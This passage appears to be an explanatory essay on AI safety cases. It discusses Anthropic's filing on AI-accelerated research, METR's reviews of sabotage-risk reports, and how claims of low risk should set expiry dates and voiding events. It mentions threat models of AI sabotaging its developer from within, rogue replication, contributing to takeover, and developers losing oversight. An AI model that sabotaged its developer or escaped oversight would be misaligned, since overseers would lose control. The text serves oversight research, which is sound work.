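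Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*), replied to METR the day it published. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In the full reply, quoted by ETV Bharat, he promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

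Five days later, Anthropic amended its stock market filing to say it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the filing concerns the company's direction, not just that model.

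Anthropic's determination brought it close to Cotra's conclusion, but it does not show that the company had crossed the threshold in July. Relying on expectations is sensible for a threshold like this one, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them has finished. A company that waits for clear scores will act late. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report and didn't say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

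Meeting the threshold doesn't mean that catastrophe is likely. METR called it an early warning and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But once it meets the threshold, Anthropic can no longer argue that risk is low by pointing to the absence of a dramatic acceleration, and has to show that its precautions are adequate for one. Its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search those records for security threats from people and AI systems. Zinner quotes a warning in the filing that the company may lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work.

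### What a claim of low risk should state

Operators in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They revise the case when the system or its use changes. AI companies have begun to write similar documents. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage in both internal and external use, and it extended the claim to future models within a specified scope.

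With a scope of that kind, the developer can tell which new models the old argument covers, but capability can still rise within the scope, so the claim also needs an expiry date. METR's claim about OpenAI's models lasted six months. The expiry formula given earlier suggests that this was about right for the middle trend. With a starting point of 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval, and an allowance of 60 days for unreleased models, horizons would reach 20 hours after 173 days if they doubled every 131 days. If they doubled every 89 days, the claim should have expired after 98 days.

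METR's report covered more than most claims of low risk require, because it also covered models that didn't yet exist. Each part could still have been easier to check.

| Part of the claim | METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | A version that is easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Six months | A calendar date, brought forward if growth speeds up |
| Models | This model and on-trend successors at OpenAI | A numerical rule for deciding whether a successor is on trend |
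| Risks and uses | Tenfold faster AI research and rogue replication | The same, with a list of permitted high-stakes internal uses |
| Assumptions | Unverified statements by OpenAI | A duty on OpenAI to report any statement that stops being true |
| Voiding event | A trend break | A measured horizon above the projected limit for that date, or a failed measurement |

The second column also needs to state what the assessment excluded. METR did not assess misuse, biological weapons or whether the model was aligned, and it warned that AI systems might contribute to a takeover by sabotaging an AI company from within. "Low risk" therefore does not cover those dangers.

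Readers should also know who could influence a report's text. OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave companies no right to approve the final version, but let them redact their own information and withdraw without public notice. METR also said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

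The voiding event needs the most care because someone has to notice it. A developer can see a jump in its internal models weeks or months before an outside evaluator can, so the developer should have to report it. A failed measurement should also void the claim, because an evaluator who can no longer measure the horizon can't tell whether the trend has broken. Under that rule, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have voided any claim of this kind still in force in June 2026, even though METR later judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.
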